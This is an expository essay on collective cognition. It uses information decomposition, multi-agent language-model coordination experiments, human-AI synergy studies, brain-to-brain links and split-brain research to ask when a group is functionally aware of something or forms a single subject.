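Most of this research concerns one person and one AI system, and much less is known about larger mixed groups. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) brings together research on networks of people and networks of AI agents, and marks many of its predictions about mixed networks as conjectures. One conjecture is that a person who directs a growing number of AI agents will become unable to check all of the agents' work. The paper defines collective cognition as a network's capacity to pursue, as a unit, the goal it was assembled for, and this definition does not mention subjective experience.

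Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, warn against inferring from a group's behaviour that its machines have human intentions. They describe an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people learned that their partners were bots. A mixed group's performance can therefore depend on what its human members believe about the machines.

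### Why high scores are compatible with no awareness

A group can outperform its members even if they never interact. According to Berger and colleagues, it is well documented that using a statistical formula to combine independent human and AI judgements can outperform either alone. For example, a radiologist in one city and an AI system in another could examine the same scans, and a clerk could combine their answers a month later. The combined answers might be the most accurate, but the radiologist and the AI system would not be coupled. Until the clerk combined their answers, the result would not have been available to anyone for report, reasoning or action.

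Interaction can also give a group new properties without making the group aware of anything. Hemmatian and colleagues describe experiments in which AI agents repeatedly had to agree on a name for something. No agent favoured any name when tested alone, but the population developed a strong shared preference. The preference belongs to the population, but that is no reason to think the population is aware of it.

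Performance is better evidence of functional awareness when the task is to report a particular fact. Some of the Boston groups' tasks involved remembering details of complicated videos. A group's use of such a detail could be evidence that it was functionally aware of it, but its score across all the tasks would not be. A group with a low *c* could also be aware of the detail, just as a person who does badly on an intelligence test is still aware of the room they are in.

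High measured integration is even weaker evidence of functional awareness. If the operators in two control rooms spoke at exactly the same moments, Engel and Malone's method would give both rooms the same phi, even if one group was discussing a failed pumping station and the other was discussing football. Only the first group would be using the information that the station had failed.

If integrated information theory is true, a conscious group would need more phi than any of its members' brains. Engel and Malone compared groups only with other groups, not with their members' brains. When the only data are whether each of four people is speaking, the estimate of phi can't exceed 4 bits, however much is happening in their brains. The group with the highest estimate in Boston could therefore have had far less phi than any of its members. If the theory is false, we would need some other reason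 to connect phi with experience.

Performance and integration may go together because people who pay attention to one another probably answer promptly and let everyone speak, which could raise both scores. In that case, the awareness behind the correlation would be the members' awareness of one another. One could test this by checking whether phi still predicts collective intelligence among groups with equally even turn-taking and equal scores on the eyes test.

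## Tests for information that only the whole carries

When Ann and Ben strictly took turns speaking, the estimate of phi from their records was −1 bit. Each record alone predicts who will speak next, so the estimate subtracts the same information twice. *Partial information decomposition*, a method that Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, separates information that several parts share from information that they supply only together.

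### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Suppose two operators each know something that bears on an outcome, such as whether a pump is running. What they know about it can be of three kinds:

- *Unique information* is available from one operator and not from the other.
- *Redundant information* is available from either of them.
- *Synergistic information* is available only from the two together.

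Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write the total for two sources as

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Here X₁ and X₂ are what the operators know, Y is the outcome, and I is mutual information, measured in bits. The first operator alone supplies Red + Un₁, and the second supplies Red + Un₂.

The purest case of synergy is the exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A corridor lamp with a switch at each end works this way:

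| First switch | Second switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Off |
| Up | Down | On |
| Down | Up | On |
| Down | Down | Off |

If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the lamp is on half the time, and it takes 1 bit to say whether it is on. An operator who sees only the first switch has even odds of guessing right, whichever way the switch points, and so has 0 bits about the lamp. The same is true of an operator who sees only the second. If they telephone each other, they can work out whether the lamp is on, so together they have 1 bit. Since no term in the equation can be negative, Red, Un₁ and Un₂ must all be 0, and Syn must be 1.

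Most cases are mixed. In the control room, the northern station will fail to restart only if the power is off and the generator is missing. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Both then hold a quarter of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether the station will restart. An operator who knows only about the power removes 0.31 of those bits, and so does one who knows only about the generator. Together they remove all 0.81.

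These three figures do not determine the four terms of the equation, so we also need a definition of redundancy. A common one, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. That gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas analyze the same logical rule with a method that counts only what someone could reveal about the outcome without giving away either fact, and they get 0.31 bits of synergy instead of 0.50.

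### Three tests of emergence

The number of terms in a full decomposition grows so fast with the number of parts that it is impractical for six or more, and the control room has eleven. Riedl and Rosas therefore describe three tests for a record of a system over time. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. This is a form of weak emergence.

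The *emergence capacity* test measures how much synergistic information the present states of two members provide about their joint state a little later. The whole group's score is often the median over all pairs, of which the control room has 55. The test doesn't require choosing in advance which feature of the group to examine. But it would miss synergy that exists only among three or more members, as in a lamp with three switches.

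The *unique information* test checks whether a feature of the whole, such as the number of open incidents, predicts the system's future in a way that no member's present state does. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test. It is also the most demanding, because it requires knowing how often every combination of the members' states occurs.

The *practical* test also starts from a feature of the whole, V, but requires much less data:

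Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum, over all members, of I(member now; V later)

A positive score means that the feature predicts its own state after a delay the researcher chooses better than the members' separate predictions do when added together. *Greater than the parts* (2021) notes that this result does not depend on a rule for redundancy.

Redundancy can hide synergy from this score. Suppose three operators can all see an alarm, and each also has a private switch. Let V consist of two facts: whether the alarm is on, and whether the number of switches turned on is odd or even. Both possibilities are equally likely for each fact, and both facts stay the same for the next minute, even if individual switches change. V therefore predicts its own future with 2 bits. Each operator can predict the alarm, which is worth 1 bit, but one switch reveals nothing about whether the number is odd or even.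 The score is 2 − 3 = −1, although the odd-or-even fact is 1 bit of synergy. With ten operators, the score would be −8.

*Reconciling emergences* (2020), which introduced the practical test, warns that the test can miss real cases for this reason. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add back the information that the test subtracts too many times. Their simplest correction adds back the information that all members share, once for every member but one. For the three operators this gives −1 + 2 = 1, which is correct. Further corrections deal with information that only some members share, and they report that the improved measures detect emergence in simulated and real flocks. But calculating the corrections requires choosing a rule for redundancy, so the result again depends on that choice.

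The test can also give a positive score when nobody interacts. For example, ten operators might work in separate buildings and have no effect on one another. Each operator's workload follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.9 with their own workload a minute earlier. The group's average workload then gives 1.20 bits of information about the next average. Each operator's workload gives little information about that next average, and the ten amounts add up to only 0.61 bits. The score is the difference, 0.59 bits. Showing that a group's synergy comes from interaction therefore requires a comparison with groups that don't interact.

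### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, made such comparisons for groups of ten AI agents, all copies of the language model GPT-4.1. In every round, each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and they did not know the group's size. They learned only whether the total had been too high or too low.

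If all ten agents guess the middle of the range that is still possible, as a sensible agent would, their total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 87, ten guesses of 8 are too low and ten guesses of 9 are too high, so the group may alternate between them forever. It succeeds if, for example, seven agents guess 9 and three guess 8. The agents must agree on a rough range without all guessing the same number.

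Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- *Plain.* The agents received only the rules and some advice on searching.
- *Persona.* Each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- *Theory of mind.* The agents had characters and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

In the theory-of-mind condition, one agent explained that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

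Estimates of synergy from short records tend to be too high, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own record. One shuffle exchanged the guesses among the agents within each round. This kept each round's total the same but destroyed any lasting role, such as always guessing a little high. Another rearranged the rounds in short blocks to disrupt how the agents adjusted to one another over time.

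On the practical test, which used the group's error as the feature of the whole, groups in all three conditions typically scored higher than their shuffled versions. But only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed individually at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling many groups. On the emergence capacity test, 37 per cent of the plain groups, 44 per cent of the persona groups and 18 per cent of the theory-of-mind groups passed.

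Oddly, the theory-of-mind groups, whose agents were told to think about one another, passed the emergence capacity test least often. In a stricter version of the test, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted what one would expect from simple agents that each search alone. Only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy in this version.

The agents in these groups also had the most distinct habits, and this was the only condition in which the guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's later error. But the third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because their agents lined up with the group's overall behaviour, not because of synergy among three or more agents.

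The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they solved the task. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better, and each increased the estimated benefit of the other by about 27 per cent. This makes sense for a target of 87, where redundancy keeps everyone near 8 or 9 and synergy lets some agents round up while others round down. The result is still a correlation, and it is hard to measure because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop synergy. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds and had to adjust for the 23 per cent of groups that had already finished.

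Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three solved the task in 51 to 75 per cent of games, depending on the model and the condition, and also showed signs of synergy. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3, one of the more successful models, sometimes reasoned in circles because 8 was too low, 9 was too high and no whole number lies between them. It had not considered that the other agents' guesses had changed.

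### People who answered questions with an AI system

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) looked for synergy between people and AI systems in data from 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered questions alone, usually three, and then nine with the help of GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. After allowing for question difficulty and participants' ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, even though Llama alone was less accurate than people alone.

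To check whether people had simply copied the AI system's correct answers, Riedl and Weidmann looked separately at questions that the system could not solve alone. People improved on these too. The estimated gain would raise a person's chance of being right from 50 to about 69 per cent on these questions, and from 50 to 80 per cent on questions that the system could solve. But a question counted as unsolvable if the system was right in no more than half of its separate attempts, so it may still have supplied some of the answers.

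A more convincing test compares the pair's results with what the two partners would have achieved separately. Suppose a person has a 30 per cent chance of getting a question right and the AI system has a 20 per cent chance. If their attempts are independent, and they always recognise a correct answer when either has one, together they will be right 44 per cent of the time. On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, people who were especially good at working with AI exceeded this kind of limit by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error running from almost zero to 13.5 points. If the estimate is right, the conversation must have produced some answers that neither partner would have given alone, because choosing between their separate answers cannot explain the gain.

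Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment in which an AI system showed people its answer, and sometimes an explanation, but they could not reply. People who saw its advice did better than people working alone when the AI system was right, and worse on all 23 questions that it got wrong. The contrast suggests that conversation matters, though the two studies also used different tasks and AI systems.

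### The argument that the remaining gain is synergy

Riedl and Rosas use these results to argue that people and AI systems had synergistic information. In their version of the equation, H is the person's contribution, A is the AI system's contribution and Y is the result of working together. They try to rule out every source of the gain except synergy:

1. *It is not unique to the person.* Skill at working with AI is statistically distinct from skill at working alone, and people improved on questions that neither partner could solve alone.
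2. *It is not unique to the AI system.* On questions that the system cannot solve, A carries almost no information about the result.
3. *It is not redundant.* On the hardest questions the person alone knows almost nothing, so the partners have almost nothing in common to share.
4. *It behaves like synergy.* People whose messages showed more thought about what the AI system knew did better with it, but not reliably better alone. People whose messages showed none gained nothing measurable.
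5. *Knowledge that the AI system draws out of the person is synergy too*, because it appears only when the two interact.

If A means whether the AI system can solve the question alone, then A never varies on questions that the system always fails. A constant carries no information, alone or in combination, so both the system's unique contribution and the synergy would be zero on those questions, however much people improved. If A instead means everything the system writes during the conversation, it can contribute to synergy. But then the system's failure when working alone does not show that its unique contribution is zero, since a well-phrased message might elicit the right answer from it.

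The evidence about people's messages is correlational. A language model rated the messages. Riedl and Weidmann admit that a clear message may get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what information the AI system had.

Riedl and Weidmann also calculated the decomposition directly, using people who gave a provisional answer before they consulted the AI system. They found positive synergy, but they point out that blind mixing would also produce it. Suppose a person and an AI system are each right half the time, independently, and the person tosses a coin to decide whose answer to give. The final answer is still right half the time, yet the decomposition gives 0.31 bits of synergy. MIT Sloan uses "human-AI synergy" differently, to mean a combination that outperforms both the person and the AI system, which the coin toss does not achieve.

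Riedl and Weidmann tested for blind mixing by examining 1,395 cases in which one partner was right and the other wrong. Someone who keeps their own answer 60 per cent of the time, regardless of whether it is right, will keep 60 per cent of their correct answers and adopt 40 per cent of the AI system's correct answers. These two rates add up to 100 per cent for anyone who chooses blindly. The actual total was 147 per cent, so people could tell to some extent which answer was right.

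The weakest step is the claim about drawing out a person's own knowledge. Suppose an engineer knows that a certain valve sticks in frost but does not think of it until the AI system asks whether anything at the station is sensitive to cold. Riedl and Rosas say that this information is synergistic by definition, because it is absent from the answers she gives alone. But if H stands for what she *knows* rather than what she says unaided, H already included the information. The equation cannot settle which definition of H is right, since it works with whatever variables we put into it.

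Even if H means her unaided answers, drawing out her knowledge need not count as synergy. A printed card that reads "Have you thought about the weather?" might remind her just as well. The card is the same on every occasion, so it carries no information in the technical sense and cannot contribute to synergy. The AI system can contribute only if what it writes varies and the result depends on that variation.

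When the control-room summary combined the power cut with the missing generator, it made available a conclusion that no operator had reached. Reminding the engineer about the valve also makes a fact available for report and action, so it may add to what the room is functionally aware of, but it would be misleading to say that only the whole carried that fact. To separate the two effects, researchers could let people retry each question after a fixed prompt such as "Check your reasoning". If conversation improved their answers more than the prompt did, that would be better evidence that it had supplied something new.

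### Parts, outcomes, delays and rules

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not specify what to count as a part, which outcome to choose, how long a delay to use or how to define redundancy. They recommend justifying each choice and trying alternatives.

The corridor lamp shows how much the first two choices matter, even when the wiring stays the same. If one operator can see both switches and we count her as one part, the bit that was synergistic becomes unique to her. If the outcome is the position of the first switch instead of the state of the lamp, the information is unique to whoever sees that switch. Likewise, a conclusion that two people at one desk reach together may be synergistic if we count people as the parts, but not if we count desks.

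Delays matter because an operator may respond to a message in seconds, while opening a valve may take twenty minutes to affect the pressure. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) examines random walkers, simple simulated objects whose movements affect one another. Measured synergy fell with longer time steps and with stronger coupling, so a high synergy score is not a sign of strong coupling. The amount of past data used can also matter. In one mathematical model in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014), synergy and redundancy are equal when only the previous step is used, but redundancy exceeds synergy when the whole past is used.

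The rule for redundancy can even produce a positive value for synergy when nothing interacts. In the earlier machine, each switch copies itself and so carries 1 of the machine's 2 bits. These are different bits, but minimum mutual information compares only the amounts, so it counts 1 bit as redundant and the remaining bit as synergy. A rule that distinguished the two bits would give 2 bits of unique information and no synergy. Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, shows that this limitation is general, since minimum mutual information cannot distinguish an integrated system from an unconnected one whose parts merely tend to stay as they are.

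This is a concern for Riedl's experiment because both redundancy rules he used give the wrong answer for the two switches, and an agent's guesses may well resemble its earlier ones. Shuffling the rounds in blocks of two only partly solves the problem, since it breaks about half of the links between consecutive rounds. The comparison with simple agents that search alone is a better safeguard. The evidence for interaction is therefore strongest in the theory-of-mind groups, the only ones to pass the stricter version of the emergence capacity test.

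### Synergy without awareness

Despite these difficulties, the decomposition makes some claims about groups easier to check. The control room was nervous only in the sense that its operators were, but whether ten agents will hit a target of 87 depends on how their guesses combine. If a manager says that a team is more than the sum of its parts, we can ask which parts and what outcome the manager means, and then look for synergy in the team's records.

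But synergy is not sufficient for awareness. All the information the two switches carry about the corridor lamp is synergistic, yet nobody thinks the circuit is aware of anything. It cannot use the information to reason or decide what to do. Riedl similarly warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, since it also arises among very simple learning agents and in how behaviour spreads through a population.

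High synergy can even be a sign that a group is *not* yet functionally aware of something. Before the summary appeared on the night of the failure, one operator knew about the power cut and another knew about the generator. Much of the room's information about whether the station would restart was synergistic, and nobody could report the answer or act on it. Once the display showed the summary, anyone who read it could do both. The information was now redundant, and the room was functionally aware that the station would not restart. Global workspace theory requires broadcasting, which also makes information redundant.

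## Linked, divided and joined brains

Ships' crews and control-room teams pass information through their eyes, ears and hands. If their members remain separate subjects because these channels are slow and narrow, connecting their brains directly might make them less separate. Engineers have built a few such links. Surgeons have done the opposite by cutting the main connection between the two halves of a brain, and a pair of Canadian twins were born with a bridge of tissue between their brains.

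### Three players and a falling block

In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) linked three people playing a simplified version of Tetris. One, the Receiver, could see a falling block but not the gap it had to fill. Two Senders in other rooms could see both, and had to tell the Receiver whether to rotate the block.

Each Sender had a light on either side of the screen. One flashed 17 times a second and meant "rotate", and the other flashed 15 times a second and meant "do not rotate". The visual cortex responds at the rate of the light a person attends to, so electrodes on the scalp could detect which one the Sender had chosen. A computer sent the choice over the Internet to a magnetic coil at the back of the Receiver's head. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate", and a weak pulse produced no flash. The Receiver then used the same kind of lights to choose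 whether to rotate the block. The block fell halfway, the Senders saw what the Receiver had done, and all three had a second chance.

Five groups of three played 16 games each. On average they got 13 right, or 81.25 per cent, compared with the 8 expected from guessing. In ten of the 16 games, the software falsified one Sender's message. Nobody told the Receivers which Sender was unreliable, but over the session they came to follow the reliable one.

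Each Sender transmitted one bit per round, but less than one bit influenced the Receiver's decisions. The mutual information between a Sender's decisions and the Receiver's was 0.336 bits for the reliable Senders and 0.051 for the unreliable ones. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the small number of games could distort these figures by about 0.045 bits. That is nearly as large as the figure for the unreliable Senders, though they call it negligible.

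The three players were coupled, and the group solved a problem that the Receiver could not have solved alone. But the flash did not resemble a Sender's view of the gap, and a small lamp on the Receiver's desk could have given the same information. The Receiver had to know what the flash meant, and a prompt on the screen showed whose decision each pulse conveyed.

### Rats, monkeys and mice

For safety reasons, the links between human brains have not used implants, but Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University has used them in animals. *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that recorded signals from the cortex of four rats and delivered them, as small electric currents, to the touch areas of other rats' brains. The linked brains solved several computational problems, including a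 forecasting task based on weather data from a local airport.

As Jiang and colleagues point out, the rats knew nothing about the task or one another's part in it. In this they resemble pedestrians who wear an efficient network of paths into a lawn. The signals represented the weather only because the experimenters had assigned them that meaning.

In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), from the same laboratory, combined signals from two or three monkeys' brains to move a virtual arm. In one version, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal movement and another its vertical movement. In another, three monkeys moved the arm in three dimensions, though each controlled only two. With long training, the monkeys coordinated better and their brain activity became more strongly correlated. The equipment only read signals from the brains, so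 the monkeys could affect one another only through their ordinary senses, presumably by watching the arm.

More recent links are still simple. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* describes one in which a person steers two mice. Software reads one of eight commands from the person's scalp, and implanted electrodes make each mouse turn left, turn right or do nothing. Each command carries at most 3 bits, and commands travel only from the person to the mice.

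For links between people, the review *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* still relies on BrainNet and a 2014 link made over the Internet. In *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?*, Bentley (2026) mentions a company's claim that two people communicated while dreaming. Bentley adds that computers can roughly decode what someone is imagining, but nobody can yet transfer it to another brain. According to *Mine or Yours?* (2026), human brains had exchanged only simple signals, most of them binary, as of October 2026.

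### How much a link can carry

The natural comparison is with the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of a brain. *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (Rosen and Halgren, 2022) estimates that it has roughly 260 million fibres, by multiplying the bundle's average cross-section, about 689 square millimetres, by about 370,000 fibres per square millimetre. The same paper got 110 million from a different set of brain-scan data.

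It is much harder to estimate how much information each fibre carries. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* estimates from the brain's energy use that an average neuron fires about once a second, and less often in the higher areas of the cortex. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) reports that sensory neurons in several animals transmit more than one bit each time they fire. One bit per second per fibre is therefore a reasonable guess, but only a guess. Early estimates for a single cell, collected in *An Optimum Principle Predicts the Distribution of Axon Diameters*, ranged from 0.3 to 4,000 bits per second.

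BrainNet delivered at most 2 bits per round, one from each Sender. A round took at least 28 seconds: ten to read the Senders' choices, eight between the two magnetic pulses and ten to read the Receiver's choice. The rate was therefore at most about 0.07 bits per second.

| Assumption | Corpus callosum, bits per second | Multiple of BrainNet |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million fibres at 0.3 bits per second | 33 million | 460 million |
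| 260 million fibres at 1 bit per second | 260 million | 3.6 billion |
| 260 million fibres at 4,000 bits per second | 1 trillion | 15 trillion |

All three rows assume that every fibre carries different information, which is surely false. Even if a thousand fibres carried each message, the middle estimate would be 260,000 bits per second, more than three million times BrainNet's rate. BrainNet is also slow compared with ordinary speech. A bearing taker on the *Palau* reads out three digits in a second or two. Those digits carry up to 8.5 bits, which BrainNet would need about two minutes to deliver.

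Joining two minds would take more than a high data rate, since an ordinary network cable can carry more than 260 million bits per second between two people's computers without joining their minds. It also matters what each brain can do with the signals. But if joining two minds takes a data rate anything like the one inside a single brain, existing links between brains are at least millions of times too slow.

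### Patients with a divided brain

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere of the brain receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. Researchers can therefore show something to one hemisphere and ask the other about it.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. An experimenter flashes the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but when asked to draw the word with the left hand, draws a fire. Each hemisphere has understood its own word, but neither the spoken answer nor the drawing combines the two into "hot dog". Another patient, known as Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left,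 and could not explain why. From the 1960s onwards, such results persuaded many researchers that the operation leaves two conscious minds in one head.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from both sides of the dispute, describe several findings that do not fit this picture. Outside the laboratory the patients behave like anyone else, and they say they feel unchanged. Most cannot tell whether two objects on opposite sides are the same. But they can tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended, and they can see a dot "jump" from one side to the other. They can also say whether and where something appeared anywhere in view. In a study led by Yair Pinto, one patient did better with some tasks on the left and others on the right, yet it made no difference whether he answered aloud, with his left hand or with his right.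 The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) announced this as strong evidence against two independent conscious perceivers.

Information might reach the other hemisphere through connections deeper in the brain, which the operation spares. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Or the hemispheres might signal to each other through the body, for instance when one moves the eyes slightly and the other notices. If so, a patient's unified behaviour could come from two minds that have had years to learn to cooperate.

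Bekir and colleagues tested four new patients in Germany. In one task, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the place either on the same hand or on the other one:

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
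| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, although she could locate every touch on that hand with her left thumb. These results support the classic picture, but some of the tests were very short. Guessing would get a fifth or a quarter of the answers right. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, but the researchers count this as no better than guessing because five attempts are too few to show otherwise.

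BT's surgeon had stopped early, leaving only fibres at the back that mostly serve vision. The researchers expected him to fail the tests of touch and language, but he passed them all. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that activity in his two hemispheres was also as well synchronised as in a normal brain. Some patients with similar remnants had shown partial deficits within months of surgery. BT was tested about six years after his, so his brain may have learned to send other kinds of information through the surviving fibres.

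BT's case lowers the estimate of how much connection a unified person needs. If he kept only a hundredth of the corpus callosum, or about 2.6 million fibres, and each fibre carried one bit per second, they would still carry about 36 million times as much information as BrainNet.

### One mind or two

The dispute continued at a symposium in March 2026, whose abstracts appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Edward de Haan reported that two patients with a completely cut corpus callosum could recognise things anywhere in view whichever way they responded, even counting only the answers they were confident about. Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients showed no sign of unified control in a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. Patients differ in how their brains were organised before surgery and how long they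 have had to adapt, so both reports could be right.

Even if researchers agreed completely about how split-brain patients behave, the question of how many minds each patient has might remain open. Some philosophers, including Tim Bayne, hold that a patient has one unified stream of experience although no single process has access to all of it. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* contrasts this view with Thomas Nagel's earlier doubt that the idea of a single subject applies to these patients. De Haan and colleagues also mention the possibility that a patient has something between one and two points of view, or that two subjects share some of their experiences.

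Bayne's position creates a problem for anyone who wants to count the subjects in a group. If experiences can belong to one subject even when nothing can report or use them together, then the ten operators might share a single stream of experience even with the display switched off. Anyone who accepts this about the patient but not about the operators needs a reason to treat the cases differently. The patient's shared body and surviving connections might provide one, but the argument would then depend on those rather than on what the patient can report.

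Christof Koch argues that the new results support integrated information theory, which predicts that the mind should split suddenly at some point in the operation. BT's unity and the other patients' deficits are compatible with that prediction. But four patients are too few to show that the change is sudden, and because BT was tested years later, his results are little evidence of what happened as the surgeon cut.

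De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. A patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, and researchers would use a brain scanner to read each hemisphere's choice separately. Two independent minds should agree about a quarter of the time. Consistent agreement would be evidence for one mind, if neither hemisphere could pass its choice to the other first.

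### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan were born in Vancouver in October 2006, joined at the head. Each girl has her own limbs and organs, but a bridge of tissue connects their brains (Grierson, 2011, *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?*). It looks like a thin line on scans. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* reports that their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, called it a "thalamic bridge" because it runs between the girls' thalami, which relay most sensory signals to the cortex.

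The twins' family believes the two share sensations. In the Maclean's article *Conjoined twins share each others senses*, their mother says each can still see what the other sees, and that they used to exchange thoughts silently whenever they liked. After a seizure, the silent exchanges came and went, while the shared tastes seemed stronger. Krista likes pickles and ketchup, which Tatiana hates, and the reporter watched Tatiana almost gag while her sister was eating.

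The scans are good evidence that the bridge exists. The evidence for shared sensation is weaker, because it comes from a parent's observations and a journalist's visit. Tatiana could have worked out what Krista was eating from the smell of the food, the sound of chewing or her memory of what Krista liked. A better test would place several odourless flavours on Krista's tongue, one at a time and in random order, and ask Tatiana to name each one without any other clue.

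If Tatiana succeeded, it would show that information about taste crosses the bridge, but not whether she has Krista's experience or a second one just like it. *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) accepts that practical tests cannot settle this directly, but argues that the twins most likely share experiences because brains process particular contents in particular places. On this view, if one piece of tissue produces the taste and both girls' brains are connected to it in the right way, they share a single experience of it. The argument is plausible, but the bridge might instead carry a signal that Tatiana's cortex uses to produce a separate experience.

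Neither possibility makes the twins a single subject. Krista enjoys ketchup while Tatiana is disgusted by it, and they talk and disagree with each other. They probably share at most part of the experience of eating ketchup, since disgust seems to be part of it for Tatiana. Even that would support Roelofs's claim that one experience can belong to two subjects, and it would count against the exclusion postulate, which does not allow two conscious systems to overlap.

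### Matching rhythms

Researchers also record the brains of two or more people at once while they talk, make music or solve a problem. In 2002, Read Montague and his colleagues called this *hyperscanning*. The participants' brain rhythms often rise and fall together, but that alone does not show that their brains have become one system.

The main difficulty is that people who see, hear and do the same things will have similar brain activity anyway, just as a shared alarm could make Ann and Ben seem to be answering each other. If the activity in each of their brains correlates at 0.6 with the alarms, and nothing else links them, the activity in their two brains will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The same problem applies to the monkeys that moved an arm together, because they were all learning one task and none of their brains received signals from another's.

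Work on divided brains gives a further reason for caution. De Haan and colleagues describe a patient whose hemispheres had lost all their major direct connections, yet activity in at least two pairs of matching regions was still as well correlated as in healthy people. Miller similarly concludes from BT's scans that areas of the brain can be synchronised without being directly connected.

Several designs can reduce the problem, each by removing a different explanation:

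- *Swap the partners.* Compare Ann's recording with that of someone who heard the same alarms on another day. If she matches this stranger as well as she matches Ben, the alarms are enough to explain the match.
- *Cut the communication.* Give Ann and Ben the same alarms with and without a telephone line between them.
- *Replay one side.* Let Ann respond to a recording of Ben. She receives the same words as before, but he can no longer react to her.
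- *Intervene.* Disturb Ben's brain activity with a magnetic pulse at random moments, and see whether Ann's activity changes soon afterwards.

Swapping partners is the easiest method, but it doesn't account for things Ann and Ben share that strangers do not, such as the pauses in their own conversation. Intervening is the most convincing, for the same reason that turning one switch off by hand reveals more than watching two stay on.

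Even if a pulse to Ben's brain does change Ann's, this may be because he hesitated mid-sentence and she noticed. Any conversation has effects like this, so a well-designed study could prove that two brains influence each other without giving any reason to think they form one subject.

### What would indicate a joint subject

A report of seeing through another person's eyes would not be enough to show that two minds had merged. Koch expects this kind of sharing to happen before minds merge. In a transcript published by Mind Matters (2025), he says that if engineers joined his brain to another person's, he would at first still be Christof and merely see what the other person saw. The philosopher William Hirstein proposed wiring the areas that represent one person's experience to the areas of another person's brain that control thought and action. He expected the receiver to have the other person's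 experience and recognise that it was not their own. This kind of sharing, which a post for Oxford University Press calls "mindmelding", would join two people's experiences at one point but leave two subjects.

Stronger evidence would show that two people had lost their separate points of view. Researchers could show "hot" to one and "dog" to the other, then ask each in private what they had seen. Two people with a good link might both answer "hot dog" but know which word had come from the other. If they formed one subject, both should report the whole phrase and neither should attribute either word to the other. They should also stop making independent choices. In de Haan's test with four options, two people choosing independently would agree ten times in a row by chance about once in a million attempts. These effects should disappear when the link is off and return when it is on.

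None of these results would be conclusive on its own. A link that passed one person's choice to the other would also make them agree, so researchers would have to check that neither choice came first. Reports could also be misleading. *Mine or Yours?* describes experiments in which one AI language model received another's internal states directly instead of as text. The receiving model did not distinguish the other's memory from a copy of its own, though it could identify the source of a signed message. If people reacted similarly, someone with a linked brain could say "I saw both words" because they had lost track of where one came from, even though there were still two subjects.

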